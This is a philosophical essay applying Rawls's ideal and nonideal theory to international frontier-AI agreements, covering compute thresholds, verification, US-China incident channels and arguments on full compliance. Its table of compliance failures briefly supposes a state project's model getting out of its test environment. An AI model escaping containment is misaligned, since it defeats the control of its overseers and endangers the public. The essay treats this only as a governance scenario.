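# Ideal and Nonideal Theory in AI Governance: Writing International Rules for Full or Partial Compliance

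## Rawls's distinction and the agreements on frontier AI

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) divided the theory of justice into ideal theory and nonideal theory. In ideal theory, he assumes that everyone follows the rules and asks which rules would then be best. In nonideal theory, he drops that assumption and asks what people and governments should do when some others break the rules or cannot follow them.

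People who draft international agreements on artificial intelligence face the same division, usually without naming it. Their agreements cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and frontier developers, the few companies and state projects that train them. A full-compliance rule sets out what each party must do, assuming that all the others do it too. An example is a compute threshold, under which no developer may use more than a set number of computing operations (FLOP) to train a model unless a regulator has first approved the run. A fallback rule sets out what changes for everyone else once somebody breaks the threshold. It might allow the others to exceed the threshold too, require them to stop selling chips to the offender, or require them to carry on as before.

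Drafters can write an agreement for full compliance first and deal with breaches later, write it for the partial compliance they expect, or put both kinds of rule into one text. Few proposals for AI agreements cite Rawls, so sorting them this way mostly means applying his distinction from outside.

### The two assumptions in *A Theory of Justice*

Rawls introduced the distinction between ideal and nonideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a book about the main institutions of a single society. Laura Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012) states the two assumptions behind ideal theory. The first is full compliance, which Rawls also calls strict compliance, and it means that all the relevant agents do what justice demands of them. The second is favourable conditions, which means that natural and historical circumstances have left the society economically and socially developed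 enough to realise justice. A theory that gives up either assumption is nonideal.

Rawls divides nonideal theory into two branches. One deals with injustice and includes the theory of punishment, the doctrine of just war, and the justification of civil disobedience and revolution. The other deals with natural limits and historical accidents, which need not be anyone's fault. For example, a society may be too poor to secure every basic liberty at once, and punishment would not solve that problem.

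When Rawls assumes full compliance, he still takes as given the general facts of human life, including moderate scarcity and limited altruism, and he rejects principles that people with ordinary motives could not sustain. Applied to AI, this makes the assumption more demanding for drafters than it first looks. A compute threshold fails even as ideal theory if a developer would have strong reason to break it when every rival complies.

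Rawls concedes that the nonideal questions are the urgent ones, but postpones them because ideal theory supplies, in his words, "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems". Without a conception of just institutions, Rawls thinks, nobody can say how far existing ones fall short or in which direction to reform them. Most of the book therefore stays with ideal theory, and Valentini notes that Rawls gives only a few pages to agents who act unjustly.

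### From one society to many

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) Rawls extended the scheme to international relations. The ideal part concerns well-ordered peoples, which are either liberal democracies or what Rawls calls decent peoples. Decent peoples are not liberal, but they leave their neighbours alone, respect basic human rights and consult their own members. Rawls argues that all well-ordered peoples would accept the same short list of principles, including a duty to keep treaties. That duty already covers an AI agreement that a well-ordered people has joined.

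The nonideal part deals with two kinds of society outside this group. Outlaw states refuse to comply with reasonable international rules, and their governments consider advancing their own interests reason enough for war. Burdened societies are not aggressive, but they lack the political traditions, the trained people and often the money and technology that a well-ordered society needs. These two kinds correspond to the two branches of the earlier book, since outlaw states are unwilling to comply and burdened societies lack the means. Rawls holds that well-ordered peoples owe burdened societies assistance, and that they may defend themselves against outlaw states and, within limits, apply pressure and force. In both cases, the long-run aim is to bring every society into the group that keeps the rules.

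Rawls holds that any policy that works toward this aim must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. AI proposals can fail any of these three tests. Sabotaging a rival's data centres might slow the rival down but still be impermissible. A treaty that opened every large American data centre to foreign inspectors might be permissible and effective but fail to win the two-thirds vote it would need in the US Senate. A promise between two leaders, with no means of checking it, is permissible and plainly possible but may have no effect. The third test also shows why Rawls wanted ideal theory in place first, since a policy can only be effective relative to some goal.

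Rawls's labels "outlaw state" and "burdened society" fit AI agreements loosely, because he applied them to whole societies and their general conduct. A government that hides one training run while keeping its other treaties is not an outlaw state in Rawls's sense, and a rich country with an understaffed AI regulator is not a burdened society. His distinction between parties unwilling to comply and those unable to comply still applies.

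### Three meanings of "ideal"

A critic who calls a proposed AI treaty idealistic may be making any of three complaints. Valentini distinguishes them and argues that philosophers debating ideal theory had often conflated them.

On the first reading, ideal theory is full-compliance theory and nonideal theory is partial-compliance theory. The dispute is about what each of us ought to do when others do not do their part. Critics of Rawls point out that a theory of full compliance specifies what compliance would have been, so we can use it to recognise a breach but not to decide how to respond. Following David Miller, Valentini lists three possible responses, which are to do exactly our fair share, to do more, or to do less. Valentini doubts that any of them is right in every case, and tentatively proposes that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power.

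The second reading contrasts utopian with realistic theory, and the dispute is over how far facts about feasibility should limit principles. At one end, G. A. Cohen holds that principles of justice do not depend on facts at all. Rawls is somewhere in the middle. At the other end, "political realists" such as Bernard Williams and Raymond Geuss want philosophers to start from existing structures of power.

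On the third reading, ideal theory describes an end state, the perfectly just society. Nonideal theory is transitional and concerns how to improve on the present, without necessarily settling what the best arrangement would be.

An AI agreement can be ideal in one of these senses and nonideal in another. A promise by two governments to warn each other about dangerous models is modest, feasible and clearly not the final state of AI governance. But if it has no provision for a government that stays silent, it is still written for full compliance. A proposal for a world agency that inspects every large data centre and punishes offenders is utopian by the standards of 2026, yet most of its clauses would concern partial compliance because they would deal with offenders.

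Whether to write AI rules for parties who may break them is a question about compliance, Valentini's first sense. It also partly involves feasibility. The realists count full compliance among the implausibly optimistic assumptions, and a drafter who expects one developer in five to ignore a rule is predicting what is feasible. But the two questions differ often enough that an argument against utopian treaties is not, by itself, an argument against full-compliance rules.

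### Who has to comply, and how compliance fails

Rawls's agents are the members of one society in *A Theory of Justice* and whole peoples in *The Law of Peoples*. An AI agreement involves both states and companies, and compliance has to hold at three layers. First, states have to join. They then have to keep their commitments, which for most AI rules means passing a law, funding an agency, letting it act, and holding any state-run project to the same limits. Finally, developers have to obey the resulting rules.

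Under international law, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a non-party (a state outside the agreement, or a developer working in one) does not violate the treaty by carrying on as before. A company's breach does not automatically count as a breach by its government. The government is responsible for what it promised, which is usually to regulate the company and enforce the regulation.

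Noncompliance compounds across the layers. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten frontier developers work in states that join, nine in ten of those work in states that honor their commitments, and nine in ten of those obey the rule. Only about 73 percent of developers then follow it, even though the rate at each layer is 90 percent. If there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, about three would not follow the rule.

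Four different failures can produce the shortfall, and each can occur with a state or with a developer.

| Failure | With a state | With a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out | A government declines to sign or to ratify | A company trains its models in a state that has not joined |
| Cheating | A party runs a secret project above the compute threshold | A company under-reports the operations it used |
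| Inability | A party has no agency capable of inspecting a data centre | A company cannot measure the capability that the rule names |
| Accident | A state project's model gets out of its test environment despite precautions | A company miscounts and crosses the threshold without noticing |

Cheating and inability correspond to the two branches of Rawls's nonideal theory, noncompliance and unfavourable conditions. For some AI rules, inability affects all parties at once. A rule against releasing models that could help a novice build a biological weapon presupposes a test to identify them. If no reliable test exists, even the richest and most willing developer lacks the means to comply, and a penalty for noncompliance will not produce such a test.

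A state that declines to join an agreement is harder to classify. In Rawls's account, an outlaw state refuses *reasonable* rules, so whether the label fits depends on the agreement's terms. A government may refuse to join because it wants to avoid constraints, but it may also refuse because the terms would lock in a rival's lead, in which case the fault could lie with the drafters. Drafters cannot settle the question by declaring in the text that their terms are reasonable.

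Accidents do not fit naturally into Rawls's scheme, because something goes wrong even though the party is willing and conditions may be good. For frontier AI they deserve a separate category, partly because developers do not fully understand the systems they train, and partly because an accident can look like something worse. Whether a state has joined an agreement is normally public knowledge, but the other three failures look similar from outside. An undeclared data centre may mean that a government is cheating, that it never built a working register, or that somebody forgot to file a form. Verification, the means by which parties check on one another, may establish that a breach occurred without establishing which kind it was. The appropriate response still depends on the kind of breach, since sanctions do not help a ministry that lacks inspectors, and technical help is wasted on a government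 that is cheating.

### What governments and companies have agreed by late 2026

International arrangements fall well short of a treaty that limits what developers may train. The most specific promises come from companies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk from a model, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments are voluntary and bypass the first two layers, since the companies made them directly, with the British and South Korean governments as hosts. They are also close to pure full-compliance rules, because they include no provision for how the other signatories should respond when one company abandons its thresholds. Companies have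 kept the commitments unevenly.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. Signing alone does not oblige a state to apply the convention, which enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council, have ratified it. The treaty covers little of frontier development. Its duties concern the effects of AI on human rights and democratic institutions, and each party has some choice in how it applies them to private companies. National defence is outside its scope, as is most research on systems not yet in use. For breaches, the treaty relies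 on reports to a conference of the parties and on negotiation between the states in dispute.

The United States and China, the two states whose cooperation matters most for any limit on frontier models, have instead worked through talks between their leaders. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, that the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI. By the end of the visit, they had agreed to hold a standing dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) announced. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had concentrated on the channel in the preparatory talks the weekend before, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

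The two governments published slightly different versions, both of which the news site ChinaTechNews.com reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said the next exchange would take place *by* November. China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place *in* November. Berkowitz adds that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term to name the dialogue. These differences are small, though even smaller ones can start a compliance dispute. Neither version mentions limits on what either country's developers may build.

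Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the governments also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces in the same set of statements, and that analysts thought such working-level steps worthwhile even though the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

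In Rawls's terms, the channel is a mixed case. It is meant for when things go wrong, and of the four failures it suits accidents best, because a government whose developer has lost control of a model can say so before the other government assumes something worse. As a rule for the two parties, however, it assumes full compliance. It helps only if the government with the incident uses it, and neither government has announced what happens if that government stays silent.

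Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. As ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he presented it as a guard against shared risks and misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and described the channel as a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Exchanging best practices mainly addresses inability, because it gives each side knowledge it may lack but commits neither to act on it.

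Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, and still publicly disagreed on AI regulation. According to Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi asked for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but nothing specific on AI beyond Xi's request.

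A day later Bessent announced something more definite, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, this widens an understanding from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. Bessent's wording also changed within one interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and the first phrase covers a great deal of modern targeting that the second does not. More than a week later, Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the arrangement would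 work.

As it stands, the military understanding is a full-compliance rule with no verification and no fallback. Other American policy toward China in the same week protects the United States whether or not China keeps its word. The Commerce Department had just tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres from which Chinese entities rent computing power, and AsiaOne reports Bessent saying that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Such measures are not fallback rules, because they already apply without any breach, and complying brings China no relief from them. Bessent maintained that the competition would not affect the military understanding. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

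## The case for writing the rules for full compliance first

Governments may end up with a full-compliance rule, such as the understanding on military AI, only because they have agreed on nothing further. Rawls and several later philosophers give reasons for deliberately starting with such a rule. None of them was writing about AI, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to an AI treaty.

Advocates of starting with full compliance defend the order that Rawls (1999) sets for principles of justice in the revised *A Theory of Justice*. For a treaty, that would mean settling the full-compliance rules before the fallback rules.

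### A target for partial measures

Rawls writes in *The Law of Peoples* that until we have identified the ideal, nonideal theory "lacks an objective, an aim". In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, Simmons (2010) developed this remark into a full defence of putting ideal theory first. Simmons holds that removing one conspicuous wrong is not enough to make a policy effective, because the policy must also work as part of a strategy for ending all of a society's injustices. As Hendrix (2010) explains in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, this can mean choosing a policy that is morally worse in the short term if the more attractive one would permanently block the way to a just society.

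An AI agreement could also lead to a dead end. Suppose two governments eventually want a compute threshold that binds every frontier developer, including state projects, and are choosing between two partial agreements. One caps commercial training runs immediately but permanently exempts government projects. The other sets no cap but requires both governments to register every large data centre, including military ones. The cap probably reduces risk more over the next year. But it may be a dead end, because developers can move their largest runs into government projects, and each government would then have a protected project to lose under any wider rule. The register doesn't reduce today's risks, but it gives inspectors a record of data centres that they will need later. The choice depends on the drafter's goal, since a drafter who only wanted to restrain commercial models would not consider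 the cap a dead end.

In *Why Strict Compliance?*, Simon Căbulea May (2021) gives two reasons to doubt that Simmons's argument supports assuming full compliance. First, people who only compare the available options can also avoid dead ends, since only a very short-sighted drafter would ignore where a step leads. Second, the long-term target could be an imperfect set of institutions that is still worth keeping permanently, designed with human frailty and the expected lapses in mind. For AI, that might be an agreement designed to survive an occasional secret project. Simmons's argument gives drafters a reason to have a long-term target, but it doesn't show that the target should assume full compliance.

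Simmons gives a separate reason for assuming full compliance. If we compare two societies in which everyone obeys the rules, any difference between them comes from the rules. If we instead assume a "normal" amount of disobedience, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the disobedience.

Ismael (2016), in *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization in Political Theory*, compares this to Newton's ideal pendulum, a weight on a massless cord with no friction or air resistance. Its period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the cord and g the strength of gravity. Newton knew that no real pendulum fits this description. He left out friction and air resistance because they vary from one pendulum to the next and obscure the effect of gravity, which is the same for all. "Ideal" here means only that some real factors are left out, not that their absence is desirable. Ismael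 adds that engineers study frictionless machines first, even though coping with friction and wear is the central problem of their profession.

Drafters can use the assumption in the same way to test a compute threshold. Suppose a dangerous model appears five years after a threshold takes effect, and one developer turns out to have hidden a training run. It may be hard to tell whether the threshold was badly chosen or just not obeyed. Drafters can separate these questions in advance by working out what would happen if every developer obeyed. A fixed threshold could fail this test. As training methods become more efficient, developers need fewer operations to build an equally capable model, so a dangerous one could appear even if every party complied. Better inspection would not fix that, so the drafters would need a threshold that falls over time or a different trigger.

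The comparison with physics is limited because physicists have equations for air resistance and can add it back in, whereas nobody can calculate so neatly how governments will react to one another's breaches. Critics such as Amartya Sen and David Enoch doubt that the ideal case helps much with choices when others misbehave.

Hendrix accepts that ideal theory comes first logically but doubts that it should come first in time, and suggests starting with the injustices we already know how to reduce. This distinction makes sense for AI agreements too. The United States and China could set up an incident channel before they shared any view on thresholds, but they would still need a full-compliance rule to explain what a threshold was for.

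### What the parties may demand of one another

May's own defence of full compliance starts from Rawls's idea of society as a fair scheme of cooperation, rather than from a target. May also distinguishes cooperation from mere coordination. Workers in a cooperative firm set the rules and answer to one another for keeping them, whereas each worker in a managed firm answers only to the management, however smoothly they all work together.

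Answering to someone involves more than having a duty. In May's example, Bruno overhears Anne, a fellow train passenger, planning over the phone to wreck her friend Guy's relationship by spreading lies. Bruno knows she has a moral duty not to do it, but May thinks he has no standing to demand that she drop the plan, because it is none of his business. If they are sitting in the quiet car, where the rules forbid phone calls, Bruno can demand that she end the call, even though it is a much smaller wrong than the lies. If she refuses, he may fetch the conductor to reproach her, which would be wrong if she were sitting in silence.

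May explains this with a duty of normal cooperation, which people owe one another by default. It includes a duty not to impose sanctions, meaning treatment that would ordinarily be wrong and that only a breach can warrant. Bruno has standing to demand that Anne end her call because her breach would suspend his duty of normal cooperation toward her, other things being equal. May likens this link to a tripwire. A breach permits Bruno to do something he was not free to do before, though not anything he likes.

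From here May argues that every cooperative scheme contains at least one rule that presupposes compliance by all. In outline:

1. In a cooperative scheme, each participant has standing to demand that the others keep its rules.
2. If Bruno has standing against Anne, he must owe her normal cooperation while she complies. Otherwise her breach would have nothing to suspend.
3. That duty must itself come from a rule of the scheme, or the scheme's rules would be incomplete.
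4. Bruno stands in the same relation to every other participant, so some rule requires him to cooperate normally with all of them, on the assumption that they all comply.
5. Part of what they must comply with is their own duty of normal cooperation toward everyone else.
6. The same holds for every participant. So the scheme contains a rule that requires everyone to cooperate normally with everyone, on the assumption that they all do.

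May calls this a strict compliance rule. While everyone keeps it, no rule about sanctions applies. The justification of the whole scheme also starts with this rule, because a sanction is by definition a response to the breach of some other duty. Complaints of unfairness depend on it too. Anne takes unfair advantage of the silence the other passengers provide, and we can call this unfair only by reference to a rule that would be fair if everyone kept it.

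In May's full statement of the quiet-car rule, passengers sit quietly, make no phone calls, listen to music only through headphones and do not try to start conversations. Anyone with a pressing reason to speak does so briefly and in a low voice. The rule doesn't cover what Bruno should do once Anne has ignored his whispered request. May thinks Bruno isn't allowed to throw her phone out of the window but doesn't have to put up with the noise in silence, and that a complete set of rules would cover such cases. The rule still binds the other passengers when one or two people break it. But if nobody in the car pays any attention to it, it lapses, and Bruno loses his standing to complain.

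A parallel rule for frontier developers might read:

> Register every data centre above the agreed size, and let the inspectors in. Do not start a training run above the compute threshold without approval, and do not split a run into parts to stay below it. Report serious accidents to the other developers within three days. Share any test results that bear on the safety of their models. Do not interfere with their approved runs, and do not try to cut them off from chips or computing power.

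The last two sentences are duties of normal cooperation. Suppose a developer learns that a rival has hidden a large training run. The rule doesn't say how to respond, but anyone who has read it can see that the developer might now stop sharing test results or press suppliers to stop selling the rival chips. Either response would have been wrong if the rival had been complying. Sabotaging the rival's data centre looks more like throwing the phone out of the window. Exceeding the threshold in return resembles Bruno answering Anne's call with a loud call of his own, disturbing everyone else in the car.

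May's conclusion concerns only how to justify a scheme's rules, so it is not an argument against a treaty with a long chapter on breaches. It also doesn't settle where to set a threshold. Several thresholds might all be fair if everyone kept to them, and a drafter could choose the one that works best when somebody cheats.

### Each party's fair share

Several critics complain that Rawls, by assuming full compliance, skips the hard problem of how to make people comply. David Schmidtz, for example, argues that choosing a principle already means choosing a compliance problem. Moen (2022), in *Making Sense of Full Compliance*, replies that the assumption serves to define each person's fair share, which is the amount each has to contribute when everyone contributes. If some people contribute nothing, fairness cannot require more from the rest, even if the group achieves less as a result.

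Moen also denies that Rawls ignored motives. If a principle turns out to be too demanding for people to follow, Rawls would have the parties choose again with better information.

In a hypothetical AI agreement, ten frontier developers decide that twenty very large training runs a year is the most they can accept, because each run carries some risk of an accident. They divide the runs equally, so each developer's fair share is two. Three developers then ignore the agreement and carry out five runs each, fifteen in all. To keep the total at twenty, the other seven would have to share the remaining five, which is fewer than one each.

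On Moen's account, the fair share of those seven developers is still two runs. A rule that cut them to five runs between them would make them pay for breaches they did not commit. We can only see this because we know the figure for full compliance. Without it, nobody could say how much of the cut was the developers' own share and how much was making up for the cheats. (Whether they should cut back anyway, given the danger, is a separate question.)

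To get the figure, drafters need a principle of division as well as the assumption of full compliance. A country with six of the ten developers would prefer equal shares per developer, while a country with one large state project would rather divide the runs by country. Both divisions add up to twenty if everyone complies. So the parties must first agree on who counts as a participant and on what basis, which rivals may find harder than agreeing on the total.

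Moen treats fairness as one consideration to balance against others in deciding what institutions should do, because people find ways around rules, and enforcing fair shares can sometimes leave everyone worse off or even make the outcome less fair. For the same reasons, Moen rejects Simmons's view that the ideal should serve as a target. A drafter who followed Moen would still work out what each party owes under full compliance, but would use the result as a limit on what the treaty may demand. That use does not depend on full compliance ever coming about.

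### Why willing parties need inspectors

Rawls gives a reason to include inspectors even in an agreement written for full compliance. People in a well-ordered society share a sense of justice and want to do their part, but they may not fully trust one another. Anyone who suspects that others are cheating is tempted to cheat too, and when people are generally aware of this temptation, the arrangement can collapse. Rawls concludes that even this society needs public penalties. They need not be severe, and the government may never have to impose them, because their main purpose is to remove people's reasons for thinking that others are breaking the rules.

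This is the assurance problem, in which parties willing to comply hold back because none can be confident that the others will. Rawls distinguishes it from the isolation problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In the isolation problem, each party does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all complied. Some invented payoffs for a developer with one rival show the difference.

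| The developer's choice | Rival complies | Rival breaks the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 4 | 0 |
| Break the threshold, assurance problem | 3 | 2 |
| Break the threshold, isolation problem | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival complies. Complying is then worth 4p on average. In the assurance problem, breaking the threshold is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so the developer does better by complying whenever p is above two thirds. A developer that thinks the probability is 60 percent will break the rule, even though it would prefer that both comply. If inspections raise its estimate to 80 percent, it will comply without any change in its preferences.

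In the isolation problem, breaking the threshold is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. This exceeds the 4p from complying at every value of p, so even a developer certain of its rival's compliance would break the threshold unless it expected a penalty of more than 1. A threshold with payoffs like these therefore fails even as ideal theory. Drafters would have to change the terms or use penalties to deter parties who want to cheat, which is harder than reassuring parties who do not.

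Inspection belongs in a full-compliance rule. Moen points out that Rawls assumes that everyone complies and that everyone knows it. AI developers keep their training runs secret for commercial and military reasons, so they need some way, such as inspection, to know that others are complying. Under such a rule, every party must admit inspectors whether or not anybody has cheated, so a government that asks for an inspection is not accusing anyone of bad faith.

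Penalties are harder to classify. A penalty is a kind of fallback rule because it changes what happens after a breach, yet Rawls accepts that even ideal theory needs some account of penalties. Strictly speaking, then, his ideal theory includes more than full-compliance rules. He also relies on a government to run the system, and no government has authority over both the United States and China. Such states would have to rely more on inspection for assurance, or impose the penalties themselves. Inspection would also put honest parties at risk, because inspectors who can rule out a hidden training run may learn other secrets in the process. Rawls weighs a similar risk within a single state, where he thinks an enforcement agency makes sense only if it endangers liberty less than the instability it prevents.

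### Whether rival states form a cooperative scheme

Someone could accept this reasoning for a just society and still reject it for a treaty. Rawls sought principles of justice, and a just society is worth having for its own sake. An agreement on frontier AI is a tool for reducing a danger, and we normally choose tools for the conditions in which we will use them. May begins with a similar worry, that nobody should defend a speed limit by assuming every driver will obey it.

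May replies that the argument applies to cooperative schemes of any scale, including temporary ones that matter only as a means to something else. For example, hungry workers at a lunch counter need a queue, and the rule for queueing assumes that everyone queues.

May's closest parallel to a treaty is a country whose dictator has just fled. Several political parties want democracy but disagree about its form, and none of them values the transitional arrangements for their own sake. May proposes a rule: every party has a seat in a common forum, a supermajority decides how to run the election, non-aligned people govern until the election, and nobody threatens violence. May assumes here that all parties behave as they should. If one of them threatens to break the rule, the others can demand that it comply. If the forum collapses and the parties have no feasible way to cooperate, May accepts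 that one of them might be justified in seizing power if it sheds no blood.

So a treaty can be an instrument and still fall under May's argument, as long as it is cooperative, with fair and reciprocal terms and parties that answer to one another. A speed limit might not meet that condition, since drivers may answer only to the authorities.

Fair terms are possible between rivals. May's parties compete for power, and the United States and China, though rivals, would both suffer if a developer in either country lost control of a dangerous model. But the parallel is weaker on aims, because May's parties all want some kind of democracy, while two governments may agree on little beyond the accidents they want to avoid. If the terms also preserve the leading country's advantage, the other country has reason to call them unfair.

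The two governments can answer to each other only if a breach suspends some duty, and at present they owe each other few duties that a breach could suspend. The American chip restrictions apply without any breach, so they are not a sanction in May's sense, and neither government has announced a consequence for silence on the incident channel. International law does suspend some duties after a breach, because the injured state may respond with countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be unlawful. A treaty could add a more specific consequence by obliging each government to keep chip sales open to every party in good standing. Ending sales to a party that breached the treaty would then be a sanction, and each government could demand compliance from the other in May's sense.

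May's argument applies to what governments owe each other under a treaty, but not automatically to the licence conditions they impose on developers at home. May thinks Bruno has no standing to demand that Anne buy a ticket, because she owes the fare to the railway and not to her fellow passengers. Likewise, if each government licenses its own developers, a company in California has no standing to demand that a company in Beijing keep to its licence, unless the companies have also made promises to one another. Licence conditions may be more like speed limits, which a regulator can set according to how it expects people to drive.

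## The case for writing the rules for the compliance that can be expected

A regulator who expects drivers to exceed the speed limit can allow for it by setting a lower one. Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, supposes that 110 kilometres per hour would best balance safety, convenience and the environment, and that many drivers go about 10 percent over any limit. A limit of 100 may then be better. It would be too low if everyone obeyed it, but because many would not, traffic would move at about the right speed.

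Drafters could treat a compute threshold in the same way. If they want to require a regulator's approval for every training run above 10²⁷ operations, and they expect developers to under-report by about a tenth, they could set the threshold at 9 × 10²⁶ reported operations. This works for small and regular breaches. A developer that hides a whole run reports nothing, so changing the threshold won't catch it. Drafters who expect hidden runs also need inspectors and fallback rules.

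### Ranking the agreements on offer

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives a general argument for starting from the options we actually have. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he calls theories like Rawls's "transcendental" because they look for an arrangement that nothing could surpass instead of comparing feasible ones. Sen writes that, for choosing policies or institutions, "the identification of fully just social arrangements is neither necessary nor sufficient" (quoted in Crooked Timber, *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, 2010).

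Sen uses an analogy with paintings to argue that we can compare institutions without knowing what a perfect one would be. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska retell it in *Partial Compliance Theory*, we can compare a Dalí with a Picasso without knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting of all. Two governments can likewise see that inspections would expose hidden training runs better than self-reporting would, even if they don't know what a perfect treaty would contain.

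Knowing what a perfect treaty would contain isn't sufficient for choosing between imperfect ones either. Suppose the governments agree that a perfect treaty would include every state and let inspectors into every large data centre. They have two drafts, one with every state but no inspectors, and one with inspectors but only half the states. To choose between them, the governments have to judge whether it is worse to lose the inspectors or half the states, and their agreement on the perfect treaty doesn't settle that.

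Even David Estlund, who defends very demanding theories of justice, accepts part of this case. In *Just and Juster* (2016), he grants that for practical choices we would only need to rank the options from less just to more just.

To rank anything, though, we need a standard. Sen also gives the example of two mountains, whose heights we can compare without knowing that Everest is the highest. A review in La Vie des idées points out that everyone agrees to compare mountains by height, whereas people dispute the standard of justice. Governments could likewise disagree about how to rank AI treaties. One might rank them by how far they reduce the chance of a catastrophic accident, and another by how far they let its own developers catch up. The governments would then have to settle on a standard, but that is still less to agree on than a perfect treaty.

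Sen also accepts that some options cannot be ranked, as Kamm explains in *Sen on Justice and Rights*. Governments may be unable to rank a cap on commercial training runs against a register of data centres, but still agree that either would be better than nothing.

Sen also objects that Rawls chooses institutions on the assumption that people will behave as those institutions require. Sen thinks the choice should depend on how people actually behave. For example, a regulator could rely on developers' safety reports or send inspectors to run a few crude tests. The reports are probably the better source if developers are candid, because they know their models best, but the crude tests are better if they leave out the worst results.

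### Other people's failings and one's own

If drafters may take bad conduct as given, a government that plans to cheat could cite its own plans as a reason for looser terms. Under Enoch's argument, it may not do this, but drafters may still take other parties' cheating into account.

Enoch begins by agreeing with Estlund that people may have duties they will never fulfil. If someone tells you to save a drowning child, replying "I can't" may refute the claim that you ought to, but replying "I'm not going to" doesn't. A theory that sets out such duties can therefore be true even if nobody is likely to follow it.

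Enoch then discusses an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. A journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper. He ought to accept and do it on time. But he knows that if he accepts he will put it off, which would be worse for the author than declining. Since he won't review it on time, he should at least decline. Estlund calls such advice "concessive", because it concedes a failing in the person being advised.

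Suppose the professor has an assistant who answers such requests. The assistant also ought to decline, but has no failing of their own to concede, because the professor's habits are part of the assistant's situation. Enoch thinks Estlund overlooks cases like this when he defends theories that nobody will follow. Political questions nearly always involve more than one agent, so one agent's expected failings can change what another ought to do.

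Enoch goes further and argues that it doesn't matter in itself whether the other agent is doing wrong. Suppose a child is drowning in a pool and you can swim reasonably well. If a lifeguard is on duty, you may not have to jump in, but if you know she won't help, you have to. It would be odd to ask whether she was violating a duty, because all that matters is that the child needs help and nobody else will provide it. Enoch calls this view Merely Circumstances.

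The view covers only how we should treat third parties, such as the child. How we may treat the lifeguard might still depend on whether she has done wrong, as it may with punishment or self-defence. For AI, Merely Circumstances bears on what a government owes people whom a rival's model endangers, but it doesn't settle whether the government may punish the rival or sabotage its data centres.

### A government, a developer and all developers together

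A government drafting a treaty can expect some cheating by other states and some under-reporting by companies, including its own, and should write the terms accordingly. It can't treat its own plans for a secret project as a given in the same way. If it says it will never admit inspectors to its military data centres, its unwillingness doesn't excuse it. The other governments, however, may have to treat that refusal as a fact and draft around it.

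Circumstances are harder to distinguish from unwillingness inside a government. An American negotiator who expects the Senate to reject a treaty can treat the vote as a circumstance, as the assistant treats the professor's habits, but for the United States as a whole, the same vote counts as unwillingness. Enoch calls such agents "entangled" and offers no general formula for them beyond keeping the questions separate.

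Another problem, which Enoch mentions only in a footnote, is that some duties hold only while others do their part. Suppose two governments must each respect the compute threshold only as long as the other does. If one announces that it won't, the other may stop too, and then the first may no longer have a duty to respect the threshold, so its own unwillingness would in effect excuse it. Enoch sets such cases aside, but treaty drafters have to deal with them because many treaty duties are reciprocal. They could make some duties unconditional, such as reporting a serious accident.

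A developer deciding whether to sign an agreement should consider what its rivals will probably do. If it expects three of them to ignore the threshold, it may have a reason to ask for different terms. It does not automatically have a reason to ignore the threshold too, since another unapproved run may add to the danger.

The developer should treat its own weaknesses differently. Its managers might say that competition would force them to break the agreement. They may really be unable to comply if doing so would bankrupt the company, but if they would only lose market share, they are merely unwilling, and they ought to sign and comply. If they are sure to break the agreement, however, it may be better not to sign, because others would rely on the signature. A safety officer with no control over the company's training runs is more like the assistant and could advise against signing without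 admitting any personal failing.

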